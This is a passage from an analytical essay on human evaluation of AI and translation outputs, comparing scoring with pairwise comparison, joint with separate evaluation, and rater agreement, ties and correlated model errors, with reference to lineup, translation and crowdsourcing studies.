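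A rater who sees one answer has to say whether it is faulty. If half of all answers are faulty and the rater leans towards neither verdict, the best policy is to call an answer faulty when suspicion exceeds d′/2, the point halfway between the two averages. The rater is then right with probability

Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Now suppose that the rater sees two answers, knows that exactly one is faulty, and picks the more suspicious one. The gap in suspicion between the faulty answer and the sound one averages d′. Because both answers vary independently, the gap has a standard deviation of √2. The rater is right whenever the gap is above zero, which has a probability of

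Φ(d′/√2)

| Sensitivity (d′) | One answer: is it faulty? | Two answers, exactly one faulty: which is it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |

The rater is equally sensitive to errors in both columns. Accuracy is higher with two answers because the rater has more evidence and a guarantee that one of them is faulty. Accuracy of 69% with single answers and 76% with pairs is therefore no evidence that comparing answers makes raters more sensitive to errors. Conflicting doses might make them more sensitive by drawing attention to a line they would otherwise have skipped, but d′ would then be larger for pairs than for single answers.

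The second formula assumes that exactly one answer is faulty, so it does not cover flaws that both answers share. If both are faulty, the rater is on average equally suspicious of each and picks between them at random. The dataset then records a preferred answer and no error. A rater with a d′ of 1 who judged the same two answers separately would catch each one 69% of the time.

Suppose 30% of a chatbot's answers contain a serious error. If errors were independent, 42% of pairs of answers to the same question would contain exactly one faulty answer, and 9% would contain two. But a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. If half of all faulty answers were paired with another faulty answer, 30% of pairs would contain exactly one faulty answer, and 15% would contain two.

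Different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. The 60% figure would not apply to long written answers, which can be wrong in many more than three ways.

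A developer can reduce the problem somewhat by pairing answers from dissimilar models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 newer models on ten benchmarks. They scored each pair for agreement on wrong answers, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how similar two models' writing was by testing how well a compression program could shorten their texts together. Agreement averaged 0.167 for pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for pairs with the least similar, so even the most dissimilar models shared more errors than chance would produce. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made no difference (0.141 against 0.139).

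### A parallel from police lineups

Police also choose between joint and separate evaluation when they run a lineup. A witness can look at photographs of a suspect and several innocent people (called fillers) all at once or one at a time. Researchers call these simultaneous and sequential lineups, and have compared them for decades in experiments with staged crimes, where they know who the culprit is.

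Wixted and Mickes (2025) found that simultaneous lineups were better in two large datasets (*Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*). In 348 real lineups in Houston, they estimated a d′ of 2.93 for simultaneous lineups and 2.03 for sequential ones. These estimates depend on a statistical model, since nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty. In a laboratory study with 6,230 participants, where the researchers did know, the figures were 1.96 and 1.69. By the first formula above, these correspond to about 84% and 80% accuracy in a yes-or-no judgment. Witnesses picked innocent suspects about equally often in both formats.

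Wixted and Mickes proposed an explanation in 2014 and restate it in *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*. A witness who sees all the faces together notices the features they share, such as hair color, and stops relying on them. This helps in a lineup because the police choose fillers who match the description of the culprit, so shared features cannot identify anyone. It would hurt raters looking for errors, because both answers might contain the same error, such as a wrong dose. Houston and Sherman found that people choosing between two items do tend to disregard what the items share.

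Other researchers doubt that simultaneous lineups make witnesses more perceptive. In *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (2020), Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues reanalyzed 22 studies with 3,871 participants and found an average sensitivity of 0.91 for simultaneous lineups and 0.99 for sequential ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Witnesses who saw one face at a time wanted stronger evidence before identifying anyone. A new experiment with 589 people also showed little or no difference in sensitivity. Kaesler and colleagues argue that some earlier studies were wrong to compare performance across tasks with different structures, because performance can differ even when memory is equally good. The two columns of the table above differ for the same kind of reason.

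The procedures also differed slightly. Kaesler and colleagues studied sequential lineups that ended as soon as the witness identified someone, whereas witnesses in Houston and in the large laboratory study saw every photograph. The case for simultaneous lineups is somewhat stronger when the sequential lineup shows every photograph. That procedure is also closer to rating AI answers, since a rater normally reads every answer.

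Unlike raters in most preference tasks, a witness viewing a lineup can also reject everyone. That option is essential because Wixted and Mickes estimate that 65% of the suspects in the Houston lineups were innocent. Raters who must choose between two answers cannot report that both are wrong.

### What people do when two answers conflict

Conflicting answers make people read more carefully, but often leave them with no good way to tell which answer is right. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers had edited each passage so that the supporting details matched its answer, and participants could not look anything up.

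Of the 19 people who started with the right answer and then saw only wrong passages, 18 switched to Germany, the wrong answer. All three people who saw one wrong passage switched, as did all seven who saw two matching wrong passages. When one of three passages gave the right answer, 11 of 16 people still switched to the wrong answer. The groups were small and everyone answered the same question, but these results show no sign that a second answer protects people from an error both answers share.

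After Lee and colleagues adjusted for how many of the passages were correct, people who saw two conflicting passages understood them better, but this benefit disappeared with three passages. Conflict elsewhere in the passages also did not help people with questions about a detail that was the same in all of them.

One participant who saw conflicting passages asked, "How do you know which one is accurate?" Others chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that matched what they already believed. Someone who saw three passages was confident that the answer was Germany because it had come up twice. So a conflict can alert raters to an error, but they may still judge by surface features or trust a majority that is wrong because models tend to make the same mistakes.

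Some software encourages users to compare several answers from the same model. *RELIC* (2023) describes an interface that shows which statements recur across samples, and its users often searched the samples for evidence before editing a text. In interviews for *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), people who saw several answers at once also described checking whether the answers agreed, although the display had no significant effect on how reliable they considered the system. Comparing answers works for errors that vary from one sample to the next, but it would miss a misconception that the model repeats every time.

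Arguments for and against a claim can also create a conflict. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Those who saw no evidence were right 59% of the time, and those who read an explanation from ChatGPT were right 74% of the time. Their accuracy was 87% when the explanation reached the correct verdict, but only 35% when it reached the wrong one.

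Another group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side. They relied less on wrong explanations, but their accuracy fell to 73% on the claims for which a single explanation would have been correct. The second argument lowers accuracy on these claims because the model has to invent a case for the wrong side. For one true claim about Neptune, ChatGPT accepted that the planet has 14 moons and then argued that this contradicted it having more than 13.

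Debate between two AI models develops the same idea. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people two opposing claims about an unfamiliar scientific topic, such as mirror life. A separate AI advocate argued for each claim in three short turns. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single advocate argued for one claim, sometimes the false one, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single advocate.

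The 57.6% is modest, since exactly one of the two claims in each debate was true and guessing would give 50%. It corresponds to a d′ of about 0.27 in the second formula above. The researchers made the task hard by arranging for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, so raters without one might do better. But if two AI answers agreed on a falsehood, they would not start a debate.

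Carro and colleagues also tested AI models as judges. When the models were not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the fall was not quite statistically significant.

Even with only one answer, people can get some of the benefit of seeing two answers conflict. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether an AI answer was correct when they could not check it. One-sided explanations made them more likely to trust wrong answers. People who saw both the answer's strengths and its weaknesses trusted wrong answers least and were still good at detecting errors.

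### Translators with one or two translations in view

Choosing between answers and finding errors in them are different tasks, so the best evidence on error-finding comes from studies in which people marked the errors. Most of these people were professional translators, who could check machine translations against the original text. Most raters of chatbot answers have no comparable text to check against.

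In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had translators highlight faulty words in news translations and record the type and severity of each error. The translators did this both for single translations and for two translations of the same text shown side by side. The same three people marked each translation in both formats, using the same response scale, which makes the study better controlled than Bansal and colleagues' comparison of scores and choices.

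Translators agreed slightly more about which translation was better when they saw both. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German.

The larger change was in how consistently each translator marked the same error. Two translations often contain the same words, so a translator who marks an error in one should also mark it in the other.

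| How often translators marked the same error in both translations | One translation in view | Two translations in view |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, pairs shown together | 26.8% | 67.5% |
| Chinese to English, pairs never shown together | 26.8% | 46.9% |
| English to German, pairs shown together | 45.1% | 78.7% |
| English to German, pairs never shown together | 45.6% | 63.5% |

Translators who saw one translation at a time usually missed, or forgave, an error they had already marked in another. This could make one of two equally flawed translations look better. Translators did better when they saw two together, so joint evaluation need not hide shared flaws if people have to mark errors. People who only choose between outputs can ignore a fault that both contain. The measure still leaves out the worst case, in which a translator misses an error in both translations.

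The pairs that translators never saw together serve as a rough control. For Chinese to English, their consistency rose by 20 points, compared with 41 points for the pairs shown on the same screen. Song and colleagues suggest that working side by side refined the translators' standards in general. But they collected the single-translation marks in 2023 for a different project and the side-by-side marks in 2024, so an extra year of practice could also have made the translators more consistent. Only the remaining 21 points are good evidence that showing the two translations on the same screen helps.

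Translators also marked more major accuracy errors when they saw two translations, but only for Chinese to English. Part of the increase came from relabeling errors they had previously marked as terminology or style. But a review of 50 passages from the system with the largest increase also found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked in the earlier format. For English to German, the mix of errors hardly changed. Song and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty is accuracy between languages as different as Chinese and English, and fluency between English and German. This is plausible, and it would mean that a second translation helps most with errors of meaning, but two language pairs are not enough to establish it.

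### Three translations at once: faster work and fewer marks

In a later study, *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), translators marked *fewer* errors when they saw more translations at once. The paper cites Hsee's work on evaluability as one reason to show several translations together. Professional translators saw one to four English-to-Japanese translations per screen, marked major and minor errors, and then scored each translation from 0 to 100. The scores in the table are averages over nine machine translation systems and one human translator.

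| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Disagreement between translators (points) | A translator's disagreement with their own earlier score (points) | Errors marked per segment | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 | 79.7 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 76.9 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 76.8 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations, which cut the time per segment by 31% and brought translators' scores closest together. But individual translators did not score more consistently when shown two or three translations, and they marked about a fifth fewer errors with three on screen than with one. The paper's error counts do not support its opening diagram, in which errors go undetected in a single translation and are found when several appear together.

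Translators marked fewer errors, which could account for much of the time saved. With one translation on screen, they spent 40.5 seconds per marked error. At that rate, marking 1.5 errors instead of 1.9 would by itself cut the time per segment from 77.8 seconds to about 61, and this reduction is about 70% of the total saving. This is only a rough estimate, because the translators also had to read the original text less often. But if the missing marks were real errors, translators may have saved much of the time by overlooking them.

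The extra errors that translators marked when they saw one translation at a time may not have been real errors. Seeing three ways to translate a sentence could convince a translator that an unusual phrase is acceptable, and so prevent a false alarm. Suppose translators mark 190 errors in 100 segments when they see one translation at a time and 150 when they see three. If 140 of the marks are correct in each case, showing three translations is better, because translators catch as many errors with 40 fewer false alarms. If 180 of the 190 marks and 145 of the 150 are correct, translators catch 35 fewer errors when they see three. Neither Zouhar and colleagues nor Song and colleagues had a verified list of errors, so we can't tell from their data which of these happened. The higher scores don't help, because translators would score a translation more highly whether they had overlooked its errors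 or correctly decided that its unusual phrases were acceptable.

Instructions can matter as much as the display. In a smaller trial, Zouhar and colleagues still showed translators one translation at a time, but gave them clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a score scale with a description for each range. Errors marked per segment rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Differences this large make it risky to compare error counts across studies with different guidelines, and could help explain why Song and colleagues found extra errors while Zouhar and colleagues found fewer marks.

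### The effect of the neighboring outputs

If seeing an error in one translation helps the translator spot similar errors in the next, a translation should lose more points when its neighbors resemble it. Zouhar and colleagues could test this because each translation appeared on several screens with different neighbors. Similar neighbors lowered a translation's score by an average of only 0.2 points out of 100, and in some conditions they raised it. This counts against a strong effect, though not decisively, because the researchers measured similarity by character overlap, and two translations can share most of their characters without sharing an error.

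Translations scored slightly but consistently lower when they appeared beside better ones, by about half a point on average. Their position on the screen made very little difference.

The tests of neighbors compared only screens that already held several translations, so they don't explain why the average score rose by 4 to 7 points when translators saw more than one. The scores also didn't rise equally for every translation. The human translation gained almost 6 points between the one-translation and three-translation screens and moved from fifth place to third. Perhaps its merits were harder to appreciate alone, as the evaluability hypothesis would predict, but one translator's work on 97 segments is weak evidence.

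Translators also gave more similar scores to translations on the same screen. With three on screen, the scores of two translations differed by 12.9 points on average if they appeared together and by 17.8 points if they appeared on different screens. Distinction bias should widen the gaps in joint evaluation, but the guidelines may have prevented this by tying each range of scores to a description, such as "needs light proofreading". Zouhar and colleagues see the narrower gaps as a sign of consistency, which is reasonable if the larger differences between screens came from drifting standards. But if the translations really did differ that much in quality, scoring them on the same screen hid part of the difference.

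### How much a first reading misses

People also find errors when they look at the same output again, without comparing it to another. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators a translation with errors already marked and let them add, change or delete marks. The marks were sometimes their own and sometimes another translator's, and the translators weren't told which.

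| Change in the second pass, as a share of the original marks | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted from their own marks | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Added to their own marks | 30.1% | 41.0% |
| Deleted from another translator's marks | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| Added to another translator's marks | 59.2% | 54.6% |

When translators reviewed the errors they had marked in Chinese-to-English translations, they deleted about 11 marks and added 30 for every 100 they had originally made. If the second pass was correct, the first had found about three-quarters of the errors they eventually recognized. When a different translator did the second pass, the figure fell to between 55% and 60%. These translators mark errors for a living and had the original text in front of them, so a rater who reads a chatbot's answer once, on an unfamiliar subject, will probably miss more.

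Riley and colleagues have some evidence that most of the added marks were not false alarms. They compared the marks of people who had not influenced one another and found that second-pass marks overlapped more than first-pass ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap rose from about 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese to English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English to German. This is evidence against random false alarms, which would have reduced the overlap, but not against mistakes that many translators make in the same way.

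Riley and colleagues also planted false error marks on words that none of the three original translators had considered wrong. Translators left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in Chinese to English and 24.8% in English to German. One translator kept 78.8%. So some reviewers accept a supposed error because someone else has marked it, which is a risk for any procedure that shows raters earlier findings.

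False alarms are probably much more common among people without professional training. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers marked errors in short texts that highlighted points from longer descriptions. Only 24% of them passed the researchers' attention checks. When specialists checked a sample of the marked passages, slightly more than half contained no error. The researchers suspect that workers marked a statement as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in the source. A second answer that repeated the statement might reduce such false alarms, even though repetition wouldn't be evidence that the statement was true.

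### Testing raters with known errors

Researchers can separate missed errors from false alarms by planting errors in known places. Lee and colleagues did something similar with their passages about Nobel laureates, but they recorded which answer people believed, not whether people could point to the mistake. There seem to be no published tests in which people search for planted errors in code, factual answers or summaries, both with one output in view and with several.

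Such a test would need to show raters the same faulty answer alone, beside a sound answer, and beside an answer with the same fault. Raters would mark the errors in each answer they saw. The shares of planted errors and of sound passages they marked would give a d′ for each setting. If conflicts between answers help raters notice faults, d′ should be highest when the faulty answer appears beside the sound one. When it appears beside an answer with the same fault, d′ should be no higher than when it appears alone, and might be lower if raters take agreement as a sign of truth.

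Planted errors can make a checking procedure look better than it is. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, a 2026 study, reports an example from automated checks, with no human participants. The researchers planted 480 errors of eight kinds in correct answers from a system that looks up information in databases. Fixed-rule checks caught every planted error they were designed to detect, and checks by a model judge led the system to withhold 70% to 90% of the answers containing the errors they were designed to detect. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced on its own. It also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the unaltered correct answers, so it was only slightly more likely to withhold a real error than a correct answer. A test of human raters should therefore include mistakes that AI models made on their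 own and that specialists have confirmed, because these may be much harder to spot than errors an experimenter invents.

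## Noise, rater calibration and ties

Raters who notice the same errors can still score an answer differently, because some are stricter than others. Suppose a strict rater would give answer A 3 out of 5 and answer B 2, while a lenient rater would give them 5 and 4. Both prefer A. But if the strict rater scores only A and the lenient rater scores only B, B wins by 4 to 3. Asking either rater to compare the two answers avoids this problem, which is the main reason researchers often call comparison more reliable than scoring.

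Leniency varies widely even among specialists. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts in Chinese painting score 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and later compare them in pairs. Although the experts could consult reference paintings illustrating the score levels at any time, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. Some of this variation may be due to the paintings, because each expert judged only one of three categories.

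A rater's leniency also doesn't affect the order of two answers if the same rater scores both, since it raises or lowers both scores together. It can affect the order when different people score different outputs, as when chatbot users each rate the one answer they received.

### Thurstone's model

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of comparison that researchers still use. Each item has a quality, and a rater perceives the difference between two qualities with some random error, or noise. The chance that the rater prefers A to B is

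Φ((quality of A − quality of B) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the same function as in the calculations about faulty answers.

Suppose A has a quality of 5.0, B has a quality of 4.5, and σ is 1. The chance that a rater prefers A is Φ(0.5), or 69%. A more careful rater, with a σ of 0.5, would prefer A 84% of the time. Conversely, if 69 out of 100 equally careful raters prefer A, its quality is probably about half a σ above B's. Qualities of 2.0 and 1.5 would give the same 69%, because only the difference matters.

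The same approach shows how much differences in leniency between raters reduce accuracy. Suppose each score equals the answer's quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.7, on a scale fine enough to avoid ties. If one rater scores both answers, A gets the higher score 69% of the time, just as in the comparison. If the answers go to different raters, whose leniency also has a standard deviation of 0.7, this falls to 64%. In this example, all of comparison's advantage comes from having one person judge both answers. Comparison would have a further advantage only if people perceived differences more accurately when choosing than when scoring.

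### Seven tasks with scores or choices

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people judge more accurately when they compare items or when they give each one a number. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each worker to one of the two methods. For example, workers either counted the misspelled words in each paragraph or chose which of two paragraphs had more. The researchers then converted each worker's numbers into choices between pairs, counting a tie as half an error. Because both numbers in a pair came from the same worker, a general tendency to guess high or low could not explain the results.

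*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reports the results again, with several different figures. The table gives the 2014 figures, followed by the 2015 ones where they changed.

| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, scores | Seconds, comparisons | Seconds, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 18%, later 17% | 98 | 181 |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 | 70 |
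| Distance between two cities | 17% | 46%, later 20% | 84 | 305, later 144 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46%, later 42% | 144, later 316 | 525 |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 31%, later 29% | 66 | 134 |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29%, later 44% | 31%, later 42% | 251 | 342 |
| Relevance of image search results | 22%, later 31% | 27%, later 35% | 105 | 185 |

Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so "error" for those tasks means how often workers disagreed with one another. In the 2014 figures, comparisons had fewer errors than scoring on every task. In the 2015 figures, scoring had slightly fewer errors for taglines, and the large advantage of comparisons for distances nearly disappeared. The 144 seconds listed for spelling comparisons in 2014 appears in 2015 as the time for scoring distances, so it was probably misplaced in 2014, and 316 seconds is the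 better figure to cite for spelling comparisons.

In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues reanalyzed six of the tasks, leaving out the circles. They tested whether direct choices followed the same pattern as choices derived from numbers. The difference was statistically significant for the six tasks together (p = 0.003), but individually only for the photographs (p = 0.001). The p-value was 0.08 for taglines, 0.19 for search results and above 0.5 for the other three tasks.

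The single tasks had less data, so the test could have missed a small difference. But the distance task had about 400 responses of each kind, enough that the test would almost certainly have detected a gap between 17% and 46%. The p-value for that task was 0.75, which supports the later figure of 20%. The test also detects any difference in the pattern of choices, whether or not one method is more accurate. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence that people do not always choose by forming two scores and comparing them, but weak evidence that choosing usually produces fewer errors.

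Rastogi and colleagues count 225 direct choices about the ten photographs and 275 derived from age estimates. This fits 45 people making five choices each and 55 people estimating ten ages each. So workers who compared photographs gave half as many answers in less than half the time, at about 6 seconds per choice and 7 seconds per age. Comparison is faster for someone who wants to judge one pair, but it isn't clearly faster per answer, and a developer can reuse a score when the same output appears in another pair.

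The study also does not compare joint with separate evaluation in every task. Workers who rated the search results saw all 20, and those who rated taglines saw all ten, so the main difference in these tasks was the response scale.

### When a choice is worth more than a score

Even if choices contain less noise, each one records only which item won, while a score can also show by how much. Shah and colleagues worked out how these two facts trade off. Suppose raters make *n* judgments, spread evenly over *d* items. If a single score has noise with a standard deviation of σ_c, the average squared error in the estimated qualities is

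*d* × σ_c² / *n*

For comparisons, they proved that the error of the best method lies between two multiples of *d* × σ² / *n*, where σ is the noise in Thurstone's model. The multiples depend on σ and on how widely the qualities vary, but not on *d* or *n*. With enough data, doubling the number of judgments therefore halves the error for both comparisons and ratings. A developer can find out which is better by measuring the noise in each on a small sample with known answers, and the conclusion should still hold for a larger project.

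The proof doesn't establish exactly how much less noisy than scores comparisons must be to have an advantage. Its upper limit is so loose that it guarantees one only when scores are at least nine times as noisy. A simpler calculation gives a better idea. Suppose two answers are almost equally good, and a rater perceives the difference between them with the same noise whether choosing or scoring. For estimating the size of that difference, 100 choices are then worth about 64 pairs of scores, because a choice doesn't record how much better one answer is. To make up for this, the variance of the noise has to be about 36% lower when people choose. If one answer is so much better that it wins 98% of the time, 100 choices are worth only about 13 pairs of scores.

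Shah and colleagues also drew groups of five workers at random and estimated the true values from their answers. For spelling, the squared error was almost the same with comparisons (0.358) and scores (0.350). Comparisons had a slightly lower error for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and a much lower one for distances (0.168 against 0.330). However, before measuring the error, the researchers rescaled every set of estimates so that its lowest and highest values matched the true ones. This gave the comparison-based estimates a scale that comparisons alone can't provide.

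Comparisons ordered items more accurately than ratings on all three tasks. On a scale where 1 is the correct order and 0 is no relation to it, comparisons reached 0.28 for spelling, 0.51 for piano notes and 0.55 for distances, while ratings reached 0.13, 0.30 and 0.09. The rating figure for distances is hard to reconcile with the revised error rate for that task, since an order with 20% of pairs reversed would get 0.6. The distance result deserves little weight until someone explains the mismatch.

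### Agreement about language

Researchers who evaluate computer-written text were debating whether to use scores or comparisons long before chatbots. Belz and Kow, in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (2010), ran three pairs of experiments on the output of early text-writing systems. In each pair, raters scored single texts in one experiment and, in the other, moved a slider towards the better of two texts, going further if they preferred it strongly. The table shows how much raters agreed on the order of the systems, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

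| Texts | Quality judged | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to people in Wikipedia articles | Clarity | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| | Fluency | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Weather forecasts | Clarity | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| | Fluency | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Descriptions of furniture and faces | Clarity | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| | Fluency | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Comparison improved raters' agreement about clarity every time but barely changed their agreement about fluency. Belz and Kow suggest that raters of the Wikipedia texts found clarity harder to score than fluency. That fits the evaluability hypothesis, because most readers can hear that a single sentence is awkward but may not know how clear a reference could have been. The experiments did not test this explanation, and the forecast and description studies had far more comparisons than scores, which could also have made the results more consistent.

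Raters also differed in leniency. Scores differed significantly from rater to rater in five of the six cases, while comparisons did so in two of the six.

*RankME* (2018) tested a hybrid of rating and comparison on sentences that three systems had written from structured data. Crowd workers saw the systems' sentences together and scored each relative to a reference sentence, so a sentence twice as good got twice the number. When workers judged one quality per task, agreement about overall quality was 0.68 with the hybrid method and 0.41 with a six-point scale. When they judged naturalness, informativeness and overall quality at once, it fell to 0.10 and 0.02 respectively. The number of qualities judged at once affected agreement at least as much as the choice of method.

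Studies of recent AI systems report anything from modest to nearly perfect agreement between raters. The usual measure is kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.43. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of dialogue from simulated dementia care, with a kappa of 0.52.

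Scores can be highly consistent between people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 model responses, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. Individuals can also be consistent when they score the same item twice. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they judged 24 items again, they gave 16 the same score for overall similarity and were never more than one point off.

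These figures can't show which format is more reliable, because agreement depends heavily on the material. Nine people will easily agree about responses that range from excellent to useless, but three experts may well disagree about two good reports. A fair test would have the same people judge the same items in both formats.

The painting study meets that condition, though it did not involve AI outputs. When Zhao and colleagues turned the experts' scores into choices on the same pairs, kappa was 0.31, compared with 0.37 for direct choices. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs when the choices came from scores and 42.4% when they chose directly. Part of that gap comes from ties on the coarse five-point scale. The experts also finished scoring before they made any direct choices, so they knew the paintings better when they chose.

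The experts agreed more when comparing, but comparing took the 15 of them about 108 hours in total, while scoring took about 7. In the same time, Zhao and colleagues could have collected scores from many more experts. Rankings based on three experts' scores already correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all five.

### Agreement without accuracy

Reliability is how consistently raters judge, and validity is whether their judgments measure what they are supposed to measure. Judgments can be reliable without being valid if raters all respond to the same surface feature.

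In the earlier example, answer A has a quality of 5.0 and answer B has 4.5. B might sound more confident, and this might affect every rater as much as some extra quality would.

| Value raters place on B's confidence | Raters who choose A, the better answer | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 57% |
| 1 | 31% | 57% |
| 2 | 7% | 88% |

If a project measured only agreement, the third group of raters would appear to be the best. Hiring more of them would make the wrong result more certain, because averaging removes errors that differ from rater to rater but not errors they share. Hosking and colleagues found this kind of bias towards assertive answers.

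*RankME* found a milder case. Scores for naturalness and overall quality on the six-point scale correlated at 0.54 when the same workers gave both in one task, but at −0.01 when workers judged them in separate tasks. In the combined task, one impression had apparently influenced both answers. Having workers compare sentences reduced that task's correlation to 0.28, so here comparison may have made the judgments more distinct as well as more consistent.

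Agreement also looks high when nearly every item deserves the same verdict. In a check of the test materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use remembered preferences, one annotator approved all 200 pairs of situations and another approved 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, yet kappa was 0, because anyone who approved every pair would have agreed with the second annotator just as often. These figures do not show whether either annotator could recognize a bad pair.

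Low agreement between raters does not set a firm limit on how well a model can learn, because raters' individual mistakes lower their agreement with one another more than they limit a good model. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical ceiling for models trained on their choices. This would be right if every pair were either obvious or so close that experts chose at random. But if all pairs were equally hard and each expert independently picked the better report 83% of the time, two experts would agree on about 71% of pairs. A model that always picked the better report would then match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three experts 92% of the time.

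Tests with known answers are more informative than agreement rates, so the tasks about ages and distances are still useful even though they have nothing to do with AI.

### Ties and forced choices

Letting raters declare a tie brings back some of the calibration problem that comparisons are supposed to solve, because raters disagree about how large a difference is worth reporting. The table applies Thurstone's model to answers A and B, with a σ of 1 and no bias towards confidence.

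| Smallest difference the rater reports | Chooses A | Chooses B | Calls a tie | A's share after dropping ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (forced choice) | 69% | 31% | – | 69% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 34% | 76% |
| 1 | 31% | 7% | 62% | 82% |

All three raters see the answers equally well, but a developer who discarded the ties would conclude that the third rater's answers differed much more in quality than the first's. This is a realistic worry, since the share of ties among the painting experts ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Zhao and colleagues found that experts who called more ties agreed less with the group, and suggest that too many ties hide real differences. They may be right, but a tie also can't match a group verdict that names a winner, so it would lower an expert's agreement even if the expert were right to see no difference.

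Raters can judge carefully and still call many ties. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared 100 pairs of AI reasoning using four labels, two of which were kinds of tie. They called ties on 41% to 53% of pairs and still agreed with a kappa of 0.71, probably because the instructions defined each label precisely.

Forcing a choice removes differences in how readily raters call ties, and it loses little information when many people judge each pair. If 100 raters split 52 to 48, the answers are probably close. But if only one rater sees the pair, the dataset records an arbitrary choice the same way as a strong preference. Belz and Kow compromised by starting their sliders in the middle and letting raters leave them there if they ticked a box to confirm that they had no preference.

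### Circular preferences

Scores always put outputs in a consistent order, apart from ties. A rater's choices can instead be intransitive, as when the rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Noise alone can cause circular choices. If three answers are equally good and a rater picks at random, a quarter of sets of three choices will be circular. If the answers' qualities are 5.0, 4.5 and 4.0 and σ is 1, the figure is still about 16%. Only 0.1% to 4.5% of the painting experts' sets of three were circular.

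A group's majority preferences can also form a circle even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Adding raters with the same mix of tastes would not resolve this, and any single ranking would contradict the majority on at least one pair.

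Thurstone's model rules out lasting circles of this kind because it gives each item a single level of quality. It also makes the stronger, testable prediction that if A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, A should beat C 84% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues describe weaker assumptions, such as that A's win rate against C should be at least the smaller of the other two rates, or merely above half. Even these may fail if raters notice different attributes in different pairs, as the work on features that line up suggests they do.

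### How many comparisons a ranking needs

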